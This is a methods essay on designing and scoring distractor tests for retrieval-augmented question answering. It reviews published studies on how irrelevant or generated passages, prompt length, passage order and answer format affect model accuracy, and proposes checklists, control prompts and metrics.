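Negated passages, which name a wrong answer and deny it, should be easy to defend as distractors. If a passage says the Petronas Towers are not in Petaling Jaya, no rule of conversation makes Petaling Jaya a sensible answer. But when a question has only two plausible answers, denying the wrong one can reveal the correct one, as in the example about students and tax. Testers should avoid negated passages for those questions.

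Won and colleagues use the word "negated" for something else. Their negated passages keep the correct answer and deny it, such as a text stating that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world. In the terms used here, that is a counterfactual passage. They replaced one passage in the prompt with each of their types in turn. On 327 questions from Natural Questions, a model with no special training gave these shares of correct answers:

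| Passages in the prompt | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Original passages, including the evidence | 32.4% |
| One passage states a wrong answer | 24.5% |
| One passage denies the correct answer | 54.7% |
| One passage is adversarial (a distractor) | 30.0% |

Denying the correct answer made the model much more likely to give it, and the same happened on the other four datasets. Won and colleagues suggest that the model relied on matching words and its own knowledge instead of reading the denial. This is a problem for a distractor test because a passage that mentions the correct answer, even to reject it, may raise the score and make the model look robust.

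It is less clear that modal passages, which present a wrong answer as a guess, leave the right answer unchanged. Amiraz and colleagues instruct the model to answer from the passage and to refuse only if the passage contains no answer. A passage saying that a quiz contestant thinks the towers are in Petaling Jaya arguably contains an answer. Modal passages were the most distracting of the generated types, and some of that effect may come from models reasonably following the instruction.

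It is even harder to be sure that a modal distractor leaves the right answer unchanged when nobody knows that answer for certain. In one example, the passage states that the builders of the pyramids may have used an embankment of brick, earth and sand. Historians still debate how the pyramids were built, so this possibility could be as good as the answer in the dataset. Modal passages suit questions with a settled answer, and the prompt should specify whether a guess in the text counts as an answer.

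### Artefacts of generated text

A distractor can leave the correct answer unchanged and still give a misleading result because of how it was written. The most obvious example is a passage about an invented event involving a real person, such as a charity event in Baltimore, which a model may ignore because it is false rather than because it is irrelevant. To separate the two, a tester can write pairs of passages in the same style, one about a documented visit to a city and the other about an invented one. If the model ignores only the invented visits, it is filtering passages by truth rather than relevance.

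Arithmetic problems have a similar fault. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which would make him 12 then and 14 when Claire was born. The correct answer is unchanged, but a careful solver might think they had misread the problem and start again.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, found that models relied more on machine-written passages than on Wikipedia passages, even when the machine-written ones were wrong. They gave each model one passage of each kind, with the correct answer in only one. GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the Natural Questions items correctly when the generated passage was right, but only 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage was right. It had answered all of these questions correctly when given only the right passage.

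They measured the preference as

(g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r is the share that match the retrieved one. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 that it always follows the retrieved one. Agreement with the model's own memory didn't explain the preference, since it remained when the memory answer differed from both passages. Two other factors did seem to matter. Generated passages shared more words with the question, and they were complete, whereas the Wikipedia passages often began or ended in the middle of a thought. When Tan and colleagues cut the generated passages short in a similar way, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.49, and that of the larger of their two Llama 2 models fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

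All the models in that study date from 2023, and the wrong passages were counterfactual, so the numbers don't apply directly to distractors, but the study is still useful for test design. If the gold passage is a fragment of Wikipedia and the distractor is a polished paragraph by GPT-4 Turbo, the model may follow the distractor because of its style. Having the same generator rewrite both passages fixes this.

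Search systems can also prefer machine-written text, which would inflate the similarity scores that testers use to show that their distractors are realistic. Recent work suggests that this preference depends on how the system is trained. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found no consistent preference in systems trained without relevance labels, which mark the passages that suit a query. Contriever, when trained without these labels, favoured human-written text on two datasets. On one of those datasets, E5 strongly favoured human-written text before training with labels and machine-written text afterwards. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which covers 13 systems and 14 datasets, also points to training with labels as the cause. Testers should therefore state which version of a search system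 produced their scores.

**Unequal length.** When the prompt set no length limit, Tan and colleagues' generators wrote more than 250 words, compared with about 100 in a typical Wikipedia passage. Adding a length requirement to the prompt brought the average difference in length below 3%. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, about 70% of the altered OpenBookQA questions were over five times as long as the originals. Adding neutral text also lowered accuracy in those experiments, so length may account for some of the harm. A random passage of the same length is a suitable comparison.

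In Wu's study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated passages and was also one of the models tested on them. Tan and colleagues found that models usually favoured their own text most. On questions where the model's answer from memory differed from both passages, the larger Llama 2 model had a preference score of 0.58 for its own passages and 0.40 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's scores were 0.68 for its own passages and 0.63 for Llama 2's. Each pairing used a different set of questions, so these gaps are approximate.

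GPT-4 Turbo was misled less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Wu's experiment, but it might have done even better on passages by another writer. Having at least two models write distractors for the same questions, and testing every model on each set, would show whether the choice of writer affects the results.

### Checking whether a search would return the passage

A valid distractor may still be unrealistic. Wu and colleagues compared their passages with the top Wikipedia result by similarity score, but Won and colleagues used a more direct check. They mixed their generated passages with documents that a search had already returned, then had a reranker sort the whole set. Their scaled ranks run from 0 for the top of the list to 1 for the bottom:

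| Dataset | States a wrong answer | Denies the correct answer | Adversarial (a distractor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, with Google results | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Natural Questions, with Wikipedia | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| WebQ | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| RealtimeQA | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| AstroQA (astronomy) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| BioASQ (biology) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

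Won and colleagues' conclusion that their passages consistently rank high is true of most of the counterfactual passages but not of the distractors, which landed in the lower half of the list on five of the seven datasets. A system that passes only its top few results to the model would often have left the distractors out.

The generation prompt probably explains this. One of its worked examples starts from a question about where Iowa State's football coach came from. The adversarial sentence is about a player at Minnesota State who came from Lincoln, Nebraska. It changes the person, the role, the university and the place, so little remains for a search system to match. Wu's passages still mention Erving, so a search for him is much more likely to return them.

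The check shows where a passage would rank if it were in the collection, but not whether anyone would write such a passage. An average rank can hide a useful minority of high-ranking distractors, so reporting the share of passages that reach the top five, or however many the system under study gives its model, is more informative.

### A checklist for each distractor

1. Search the passage for the dataset's answer, its alternative names and the model's memory answer.
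2. Run an entailment check on the correct answer and on the wrong target, and reject the passage if it implies either.
3. Check that the passage doesn't state some other answer.
4. Read the question and passage together, and look for pronouns, shared names and quantities that now have two readings.
5. Ask people who don't know the planted answer what the passage alone would lead them to say.
6. Repeat the checks on any group of passages that will share a prompt.
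7. Give the model a way to say that it isn't sure, or drop the questions it can't answer from memory.
8. Match the distractor to the gold passage in style, length and completeness.
9. Use passages from at least two writers, and report separately the results of any model tested on its own text.
10. Mix the passage with real search results, rerank them, and record whether it would have reached the model.
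11. Publish the number of passages that failed each check, along with a few borderline cases that passed.

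## Arranging evidence, distractors and answer options in the prompt

The same distractor can mislead a model often or rarely, depending on what else is in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 Turbo read one of Wu and colleagues' closest distractors on its own, it switched to the wrong target on 22.5% of PopQA questions. When the prompt also included a passage supporting the answer it gave from memory, it switched on only 1.7%. The prompt's layout is therefore part of the experiment, and the tester has to decide how many passages to include, their length and order, and how the model gives its answer.

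### Adding distractors and adding evidence

For each question, Wu and colleagues had three generated passages that pointed to the same wrong target. They gave two models either the passage with the highest similarity score or all three, with and without a supporting passage. These are the misrepresentation ratios in per cent:

| Passages in the prompt | PopQA: GPT-3.5 Turbo | PopQA: Llama2-7B | EntityQuestions: GPT-3.5 Turbo | EntityQuestions: Llama2-7B |
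| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One distractor | 22.5 | 83.5 | 11.9 | 68.4 |
| Three distractors | 27.4 | 91.1 | 11.8 | 77.9 |
| One distractor and a supporting passage | 1.7 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Three distractors and a supporting passage | 5.5 | 42.4 | 1.6 | 28.4 |

The supporting passage makes the biggest difference, but the test used a favourable one, the model's own background text, which had already passed the consistency check. Without distractors, the ratio should therefore be close to zero. A Wikipedia passage might be less effective at keeping distractors from changing the answer, since models tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

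The supporting passage can also be false. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated background text stating that the statesman Axel Oxenstierna built Åkerö Castle, but its founder was Carl Gustaf Tessin.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models become easier to distract as irrelevant passages accumulate. Most of their results support this, including Llama2-7B's large jump from 11.8% to 42.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception on EntityQuestions, where its ratio without a supporting passage was 11.9% with one distractor and 11.8% with three.

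Going from one distractor to three also makes the prompt longer, increases the mentions of Baltimore, and means that three passages, rather than one, appear to connect Erving with the city. To hold the length constant, the tester can compare three distractors with one distractor and two random passages. To avoid the repeated connection to one city, they can write each distractor to suggest a different city.

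Wu and colleagues don't report how often the models said they were unsure in these prompts. As in the comparison of grades, part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 22.5% to 27.4% could therefore come from giving a definite answer more often.

### Multiple choice, true or false, or a free answer

Wu and colleagues also asked the same questions in three formats, each time with three distractors and a supporting passage. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore" among the options. In the true-or-false version, the model has to judge that sentence by itself. In the free version, it gets only the passages and the question. The misrepresentation ratios in per cent were:

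| Format | PopQA: GPT-3.5 Turbo | PopQA: Llama2-7B | EntityQuestions: GPT-3.5 Turbo | EntityQuestions: Llama2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 5.5 | 42.4 | 1.6 | 28.4 |
| True or false | 3.3 | 20.4 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Free answer | 2.7 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 4.7 |

Listing a wrong answer as an option makes the error easier in several ways. None of the passages states that Erving was born in Baltimore, but the option does, so the model only has to accept the faulty conclusion, not draw it. The list also narrows the possible answers from all the cities in the world to two. And a model can pick an option by matching words, without checking whether the passages are relevant. With three distractors and one supporting passage, more passages match Baltimore than match the memory answer, which might explain why the extra distractors hurt Llama2-7B so much.

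The question about the screenwriter of *The Man* is one example of the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Gore Vidal from a list of answer options, but without the list it named Jim Piddock, the answer it had given from memory.

True-or-false questions misled GPT-3.5 Turbo less than multiple choice on PopQA but more on EntityQuestions (2.9% against 1.6%). This may be because the true-or-false prompt shows only the false statement, without the memory answer for comparison. A model may also tend to agree with any statement it is asked to judge. The tester can check for this by asking about the same statement without the distractors, and by asking about the memory answer as a true-or-false question. If the model calls both statements true, the tester can learn little from its answers about the effect of the passages.

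The smallest differences in the table should be read with caution. GPT-3.5 Turbo also matched each free answer to one of the options, and it agreed with the human majority on 97% of 300 examples. This 3% error rate is larger than the ratios of 0.6% and 2.7% that the matching produced.

For most purposes, free answers should be the main format, since people rarely give a question-answering system a list of options. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options matters. Wu and colleagues shuffled the options, which stops a preference for the first one from always favouring the same answer but doesn't remove the preference. With three options in random order, a model that always picks the first would choose the wrong target on a third of the questions, as would a model that guesses. Asking each question three times, with each option appearing once in each position, reveals a model that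 always picks the first, because its answer changes with the order.

### A small share of distractors in a long prompt

Wu's prompts hold at most a handful of passages, while some current systems collect hundreds before they answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested how accuracy changes as distractors take up more of a long prompt. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Take a question and its gold passage from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA or HotpotQA.
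2. Find distractors on Wikipedia with BM25, a search method that scores shared keywords, and have GPT-4o mini remove any that contain the answer.
3. Fill the prompt to a fixed length, between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, with a chosen share of distractors. The remaining filler is either random Wikipedia passages or a few simple sentences, such as "The grass is green", repeated over and over.
4. Shuffle all the passages and ask the question.

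They used 200 questions for each setting and raised the share of distractors from 0% to 100%. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, these are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions with the repeated sentences as filler:

| Share of distractors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
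| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Most of the damage comes early. Gao and colleagues measure this with a drop ratio, the part of the total loss that occurs in the first tenth:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If each additional distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. Gao and colleagues report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in this setting, but their accuracies for that model give 0.63. The value for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.58, so they may have mixed up the two models. For both models, more than half of the loss comes from the first tenth of the distractors.

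Their explanation rests on how attention works. An attention head gives every token in the prompt a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the resulting weights add up to one. Tokens therefore compete, and a slightly higher score can bring a much larger weight. If p is the share of the filler that consists of distractors, the weight on the gold passage is

attention on gold = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

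Here a is the total weight that the filler would have, relative to the gold passage, if it contained no distractors. The number b is the same quantity if the filler were all distractors, and c is the relative weight of the question and instructions. (The paper's definitions omit the length of the gold passage, which changes the size of a and b but not their ratio.)

Suppose that b is e⁴, or about 55, times as large as a, and that a is large enough for the 1 and c to be ignored. Compared with a prompt without distractors, the attention left on the gold passage is then

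1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

With p = 0.1, this is 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 53.6), or about 0.16. Turning the first tenth of the filler into distractors removes about 84% of the attention on the gold passage. Turning the other nine tenths into distractors as well reduces that attention from 16% of its original level to about 2%, which is a large relative fall but a much smaller absolute one than the first.

The value e⁴ is conservative. Gao and colleagues compared the scores that distractors and repeated filler sentences received from the small set of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant text. Distractors scored 5.83 higher on average, so a distractor token counts about 340 times as much as a filler token.

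The formula explains the shape of the curve better than its height. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of the questions when everything except the gold passage was a distractor, so a model can apparently answer with very little attention on the evidence, or from memory. Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening the attention weights at inference, which should have favoured the gold passage, but accuracy fell. They suggest the change disrupted what the model had learned in training, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't add support for the formula.

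The name of the effect also makes the first batch of distractors sound smaller than it was. At 128,000 tokens, a tenth of the prompt is about 100 passages. Even 1% is about ten passages, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 1.5 points. At 4,000 tokens, closer to an ordinary distractor test, the same model scored 89.0% with no distractors, 89.5% with a tenth and 82.5% with only distractors, so there was no sharp early drop. The effect was also weaker for the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on PopQA, where the first tenth accounted for 4 of the 18 points it lost.

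All of these distractors came from a search, not a generator. A hundred retrieved passages about Erving would mention many cities, but a generator could name Baltimore in every one. The curve for generated distractors might therefore keep falling for longer, as more passages agree with each other. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) also kept the length fixed and found that one model, a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored lower as distractor density rose.

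### Separating distraction from length

Adding a distractor makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the evidence from the question with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space. On a task that involved adding three numbers from a list, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 48%. Scores still dropped by up to 20% when the blank space came before the evidence, so the distance between evidence and question wasn't the only cause. GPT-4o was much less affected, losing at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks.

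*MUDDLE* applies the usual control, random text of the same length, to whole documents. The benchmark has 270 questions, each about one long document, and presents every question in five ways: with the source document alone, with two or four similar documents added, and with two or four random ones. The random documents are simply the similar documents of other questions. This is a neat choice, because both groups then come from the same collection and have similar lengths (10 to 40 pages each). Only their relation to the question differs. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models received the documents as text:

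| Documents added to the source | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two similar | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four similar | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Adding two similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 3.0 points more than adding two random ones (8 of 270 questions), and adding four lowered it by 4.1 points more (11 questions). The difference is statistically significant when the two sizes are combined. There was no consistent gap for the other two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with four similar documents than with four random ones, and Grok 4.3 did better with two similar documents than with two random ones.

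The lengths also don't match perfectly. With two documents added, the prompts had almost the same median number of pages (84 and 86), but the version with similar documents had about 11% more characters. The effects are so small that the extra text could account for part of the gap. Testers should match passages by number of tokens rather than pages.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, used a similar control with short passages. Each prompt held 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of them with the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were top results from BM25. In the control, they replaced 15 of the 19 with excerpts from far down the ranking. These are the shares of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

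| Excerpts in the prompt | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold excerpt only | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Gold excerpt and 19 distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Gold excerpt, 4 distractors and 15 low-ranked excerpts | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Phi-2 lost 28 points with the distractors and got only 6 of them back in the control. The other 22 may not all be due to prompt length, because the control still contained four of the 19 distractors. If the first few distractors do most of the harm, as in Gao's long prompts, these four could account for much of the remaining loss. Replacing all 19 would better separate the effect of length from that of the distractors. The result also depends on the size of the excerpts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact-match gain disappeared when they were 80 words instead of 50.

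The number of documents in a prompt can affect scores even when the total length is fixed. *More Documents, Same Length* started with 20 paragraphs for each question, two to four of which held the evidence. It then removed distractors a few at a time and extended the remaining paragraphs with the surrounding Wikipedia text, so the total length and the position of the evidence hardly changed. Most models scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, although Qwen2 did about equally well throughout. A tester who replaces three short distractors with one long random passage would therefore change the number of documents as well as their relevance.

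Removing distractors also shortens the prompt, so a comparison that doesn't control for length can be misleading. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens, made up of 80% distractors and 20% random passages, and removed distractors until 27,000 tokens were left. In a second version, they started with the opposite mixture and removed random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions until the prompts were down to about 47,000 tokens, which shows that most of the improvement in the first version came from shortening the prompt. The results diverged only near the end, when the first version had almost no distractors left and the second contained almost only distractors.

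A test that holds prompt length fixed can be repeated at several lengths. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including leading ones of that year, on finding one sentence in a long text. Chroma sells search software, so it has an interest in showing that models need well-chosen text. The question was which writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the four hand-written distractors attributed advice to a professor, for example, or described the worst advice instead of the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the surrounding text got longer. A test with five short passages may therefore underestimate the problem for a system that reads 100,000 tokens at once. But Chroma used only one target sentence and four distractors for each of its two topics, so the size of the effect could depend on those particular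 sentences.

### The order of the passages

Position can change the score almost as much as adding a distractor does. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, put five passages before the question and moved two of them around: the gold passage and a hard distractor, by the threshold that Amiraz and colleagues used. Weak distractors filled the other places. These are Qwen-2.5-7B's percentages of correct answers, averaged over three question sets:

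| Place of the hard distractor | Gold passage first | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hard distractor | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Third | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Fifth | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

With a hard distractor present, accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 76.7% depending only on the order of the passages. The model used the gold passage best when it came last, right before the question, and a distractor was also most harmful there. With the gold passage in the same positions, the hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 7.4 points in fifth place and 6.1 in third. Two testers using identical passages could therefore report different amounts of distraction if one of them always put the distractor last.

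The effect of position varies across studies. Chroma placed its target sentence at 11 different depths and saw no notable difference. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* found that evidence in the middle was harder to use, but less so on easier tasks. In prompts made from real search results, Cuconasu and colleagues found that carefully chosen orders did no better than random ones. Search tends to rank both useful and distracting passages near the top, so an order that puts useful passages in better positions does the same for distracting ones.

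With one gold passage and one distractor, the tester can run both orders and average the results, as Amiraz and colleagues did. Five passages have 120 possible orders, but the tester can put each passage in every position once with only five, by rotating the passages one place each time. Drawing one random order for each question takes fewer runs, but relies on having enough questions to average out the effects of position.

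Whichever method the tester chooses, the order should stay the same when the control replaces the distractor. *MUDDLE* randomly picks the source document's position separately for each question and condition. All models get the same arrangement, but for the same question the source may come first among the similar documents and last among the random ones. Over 270 questions this should mostly add noise, but that noise matters when measuring a gap of 8 questions.

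Some designs fix the position of the evidence instead of shuffling it. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) always adds unrelated text before the evidence, so the evidence stays close to the question as the prompt grows. This makes the prompts easy to compare, but the results apply only to evidence in a favourable position.

### A recommended layout

For the Erving question, a good starting point is five passages of about 100 words each, followed by the question and a free answer. The tester then changes only what fills the five places:

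| Prompt | Passages | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold only | Gold passage | Shows whether the model can use the evidence |
| Gold control | Gold passage and four random passages | Shows the cost of extra text |
| One distractor | Gold passage, one distractor and three random passages | Shows the effect of the distractor when compared with the gold control |
| Four distractors, one target | Gold passage and four distractors that name Baltimore | Shows the effect of number and agreement together |
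| Four distractors, four targets | Gold passage and four distractors that name different cities | Shows the effect of number without agreement |
| No-evidence control | Five random passages | Shows whether the model answers from memory or declines |
| Distractor without evidence | One distractor and four random passages | Shows the effect of the distractor when nothing supports the right answer |

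The random passages should match the distractors in token count and style and, where possible, should come from the distractors of unrelated questions, as in *MUDDLE*. For a birthplace question, the random passage should cover a different relation, such as who founded a castle, because a passage about another person's birthplace would introduce a new city. Each distractor should appear in exactly the same position as the random passage it replaces in the corresponding control prompt.

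With 1,000 questions and one random order per question, this design needs 7,000 prompts. Using all five rotations for the six longer prompts raises the total to 31,000. If money is short, the rotations are worth keeping for the gold control and the one-distractor prompt, since the main result is the difference between those two prompts.

A second test can present a few hundred of the same questions as multiple choice, repeating each question so that every option appears once in each position. The results can be compared with Wu's main results and show how much listing a wrong answer among the options raises the ratio for the model under test.

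Tests of a system that reads long prompts should also include the gold control and a few shares of distractors at the prompt length the system uses. At 32,000 tokens, a 1% share of distractors is two or three passages and a 10% share is about 26. Few testers could write and check 26 distractors for every question, so at that length it makes sense to take most of them from a search, as Gao and colleagues did, and to report any generated ones separately.

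## Scoring the answers and reading the scores

The tester now has a reply for every question and layout. If the model didn't answer "Baltimore", it may have kept its memory answer or declined to answer, and a single percentage can't distinguish these outcomes.

### Switching and abstaining

In Wu and colleagues' main format, the model chooses between the wrong target, "I'm not sure" and its memory answer. If it chooses them on s, u and k of n questions, then:

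misrepresentation ratio: M = s / n

uncertainty ratio: U = u / n

share of memory answers kept: K = k / n = 1 − M − U

The last step assumes that every reply is one of the three options. When the prompt also contains a gold passage, Wu and colleagues add its answer as a fourth option and don't count a switch to that answer as misrepresentation, so subtraction no longer gives K.

Neither the misrepresentation ratio nor the uncertainty ratio means much without the other. A model that always outputs "I'm not sure" gets a perfect misrepresentation ratio of zero, and one that outputs "Baltimore" every time gets an uncertainty ratio of zero.

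In the PopQA results described earlier, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstentions fell from 72.3% with unrelated passages to 28.3% with related ones. The wrong target's share of answers rose by 17 points, and the memory answer's share rose by 27.

One way to allow for this is to look only at committed answers, meaning all replies except "I'm not sure". The share of these that name the wrong target is

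C = M / (1 − U)

These are the PopQA figures for all four models, in per cent:

| Model | Unrelated: M | Unrelated: C | Related: M | Related: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 31.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 18.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 |

Gemini Pro has the lowest misrepresentation ratio in both grades, but GPT-4 Turbo has the lowest share of wrong targets among committed answers. Gemini Pro looks robust largely because it declined to answer 74.2% of the questions with unrelated passages and 45.3% of those with related ones.

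C has its own weakness, because we don't know what the model would have said on the questions it declined. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered them all, its switch rate could have been from 5.5% to 77.8% with unrelated passages and from 22.5% to 50.8% with related ones. These ranges overlap, so the ratios alone can't prove that related passages made the model switch more often. Comparing only the questions it answered with both kinds of passage would give stronger evidence.

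Whether more answers are worth more errors depends on how bad an error is. Suppose that an abstention has a penalty of 1, a switch has a penalty of w and a kept memory answer has no penalty. The total penalty per hundred questions is then 5.5w + 72.3 with unrelated passages and 22.5w + 28.3 with related ones. These totals are equal when w is about 2.6, so by this measure the related passages did more damage only if a wrong answer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as no answer. That is probably true for a medical system but may not be for a trivia game.

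Abstentions also affect scores in the true-or-false format. Wu and colleagues count a model as distracted only if it replies "true", so a reply that there isn't enough information counts as resistance. Some of the lower ratios in that format may therefore come from abstentions. Testers should record abstentions separately in this format too.

### What a switch proves

Wu and colleagues define the misrepresentation ratio as the rate at which models change their answers because of irrelevant information. But the ratio is calculated only from which option the model chose, not why it chose it. With unrelated passages on PopQA, Llama2-7B scored 72.2%, far above the 33% expected from guessing. So the model wasn't just guessing, but the passage may not have been what led it to the wrong target.

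One possibility is the list of options. The model gave its memory answer in its own words, without a list. In the test, that answer stands next to a template sentence such as "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore", and a weak model might prefer the template sentence even with no passage in the prompt. Three controls would help to find the cause:

1. Show the same question and options without a passage.
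2. Show them with a random passage of the same length as the distractor.
3. Repeat each prompt several times to see how often the answer changes by itself.

Llama2-7B chose the wrong target 72% of the time with the unrelated passage. Suppose it also did so 40% of the time with no passage and 45% with a random one. The options alone would then account for 40 of the 72 points, the presence of any text for 5, and the content of the passage for only 27.

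Tests need to be repeated because models don't always give the same answer twice. Commercial models can vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*).

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) measured how large this variation can be. A DeepSeek model answered 400 items from Natural Questions using passages from a web collection. It answered each question twice with the search limited to one of the collection's seven parts, and twice with the search covering all seven. A second model judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. Answers disagreed in 21.1% of pairs based on different versions of the collection and in 10.9% of pairs from identical prompts, so only about half of the disagreement was due to the change in passages.

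When the same comparison was made by exact wording, after standard clean-up of the text, 81.2% of answers differed between versions. But 74.8% differed even when nothing had changed, so a tester who counts every new wording as a change will mostly be counting noise.

Ning subtracts the disagreement between repeats from the disagreement between versions. This works without a planted wrong answer, but the result isn't the share of answers that changed. Suppose a model always answers East Meadow without the distractor and answers Baltimore half the time with it. Answers with and without the distractor disagree 50% of the time. Repeats never disagree without it and disagree 50% of the time with it, an average of 25%. The difference is 25 points, although half of the answers changed. In a distractor test we know the planted wrong answer, so it is simpler to ask each question several times in both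 conditions and subtract the share of Baltimore answers without the distractor from the share with it.

A stricter rule counts only stable changes, where the repeats agree within each condition but differ between conditions. Ning found these on 40 of the 400 questions. This rule misses distractors that work only some of the time, but it works well for choosing examples to publish.

A tester can also check the whole procedure with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. For the Erving question, the tester would run the control prompt twice and score the second run as though it contained the distractor. If this gives a switch rate of 4%, a rate of 5% with the real distractor is little evidence that the distractor had an effect. *evalci*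 (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Gains and losses on the same questions

When the prompt contains the gold passage, the natural score is accuracy with and without the distractor. In an invented example with 200 questions, the control prompt contains the gold passage and four random passages, and the test prompt replaces one random passage with a distractor.

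| | Right with the distractor | Wrong with the distractor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in the control | 140 | 24 | 164 |
| Wrong in the control | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 75%, a loss of 7 points, or 14 questions. But the model lost 24 correct answers and gained 10, so 34 answers changed between correct and incorrect. A model that lost 14 correct answers and gained none would have the same two accuracies.

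If the distractor had no effect and all the changes were random, the model would gain about as many correct answers as it lost. The net loss of 14 is therefore a fair estimate of the effect on accuracy. It understates the harm if the distractor helped on some questions, perhaps by triggering recall of a related fact. Repeating the prompts for the 10 improved questions would show which improvements are real.

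Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, use the same kind of table to compare search systems. They divide the losses by the number of earlier successes, which here gives 24 / 164, or 14.6%. In one comparison, a new search system found useful passages for 2,959 questions, compared with 1,600 for the old one. It also failed on 63 questions for which the old system had succeeded, a loss that an average would hide.

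A table of right and wrong answers leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. In Ning's study, 46 of 800 paired answers went from matching the reference answer to not matching it, and 34 went the other way, for a net loss of 1.5 points. Another 155 pairs changed from one non-matching answer to a different one, as when a model wrongly answers that Erving was born in Philadelphia and then switches to Baltimore. These changes can't affect accuracy, but the misrepresentation ratio counts them as switches.

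The tester should therefore record what the model answered in place of each lost answer. If it gave the wrong target for 13 of the 24, some other city for 4 and "I'm not sure" for 7, the distractor's suggestion explains at most 13 of the losses.

### Scores that rank models differently

The published scores answer different questions. In the table below, A₀ is accuracy without the distractor and A₁ is accuracy with it.

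| Score | Calculation | What it measures | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch rate | s / n | How often the model gives the planted answer | The model often abstains, or picks that answer anyway |
| Accuracy loss | A₀ − A₁ | Extra failures per hundred questions | Gains offset losses, or A₀ is already low |
| Relative loss | (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ | The share of the model's accuracy that disappears | A₀ is small, so a few questions make a large share |
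| No-degradation rate | 1 − losses / n | How often the passages do no harm | The model was wrong to begin with |
| Distracting effect | 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE") | How likely the model is to answer when it should refuse | The model ignores the instruction to refuse |

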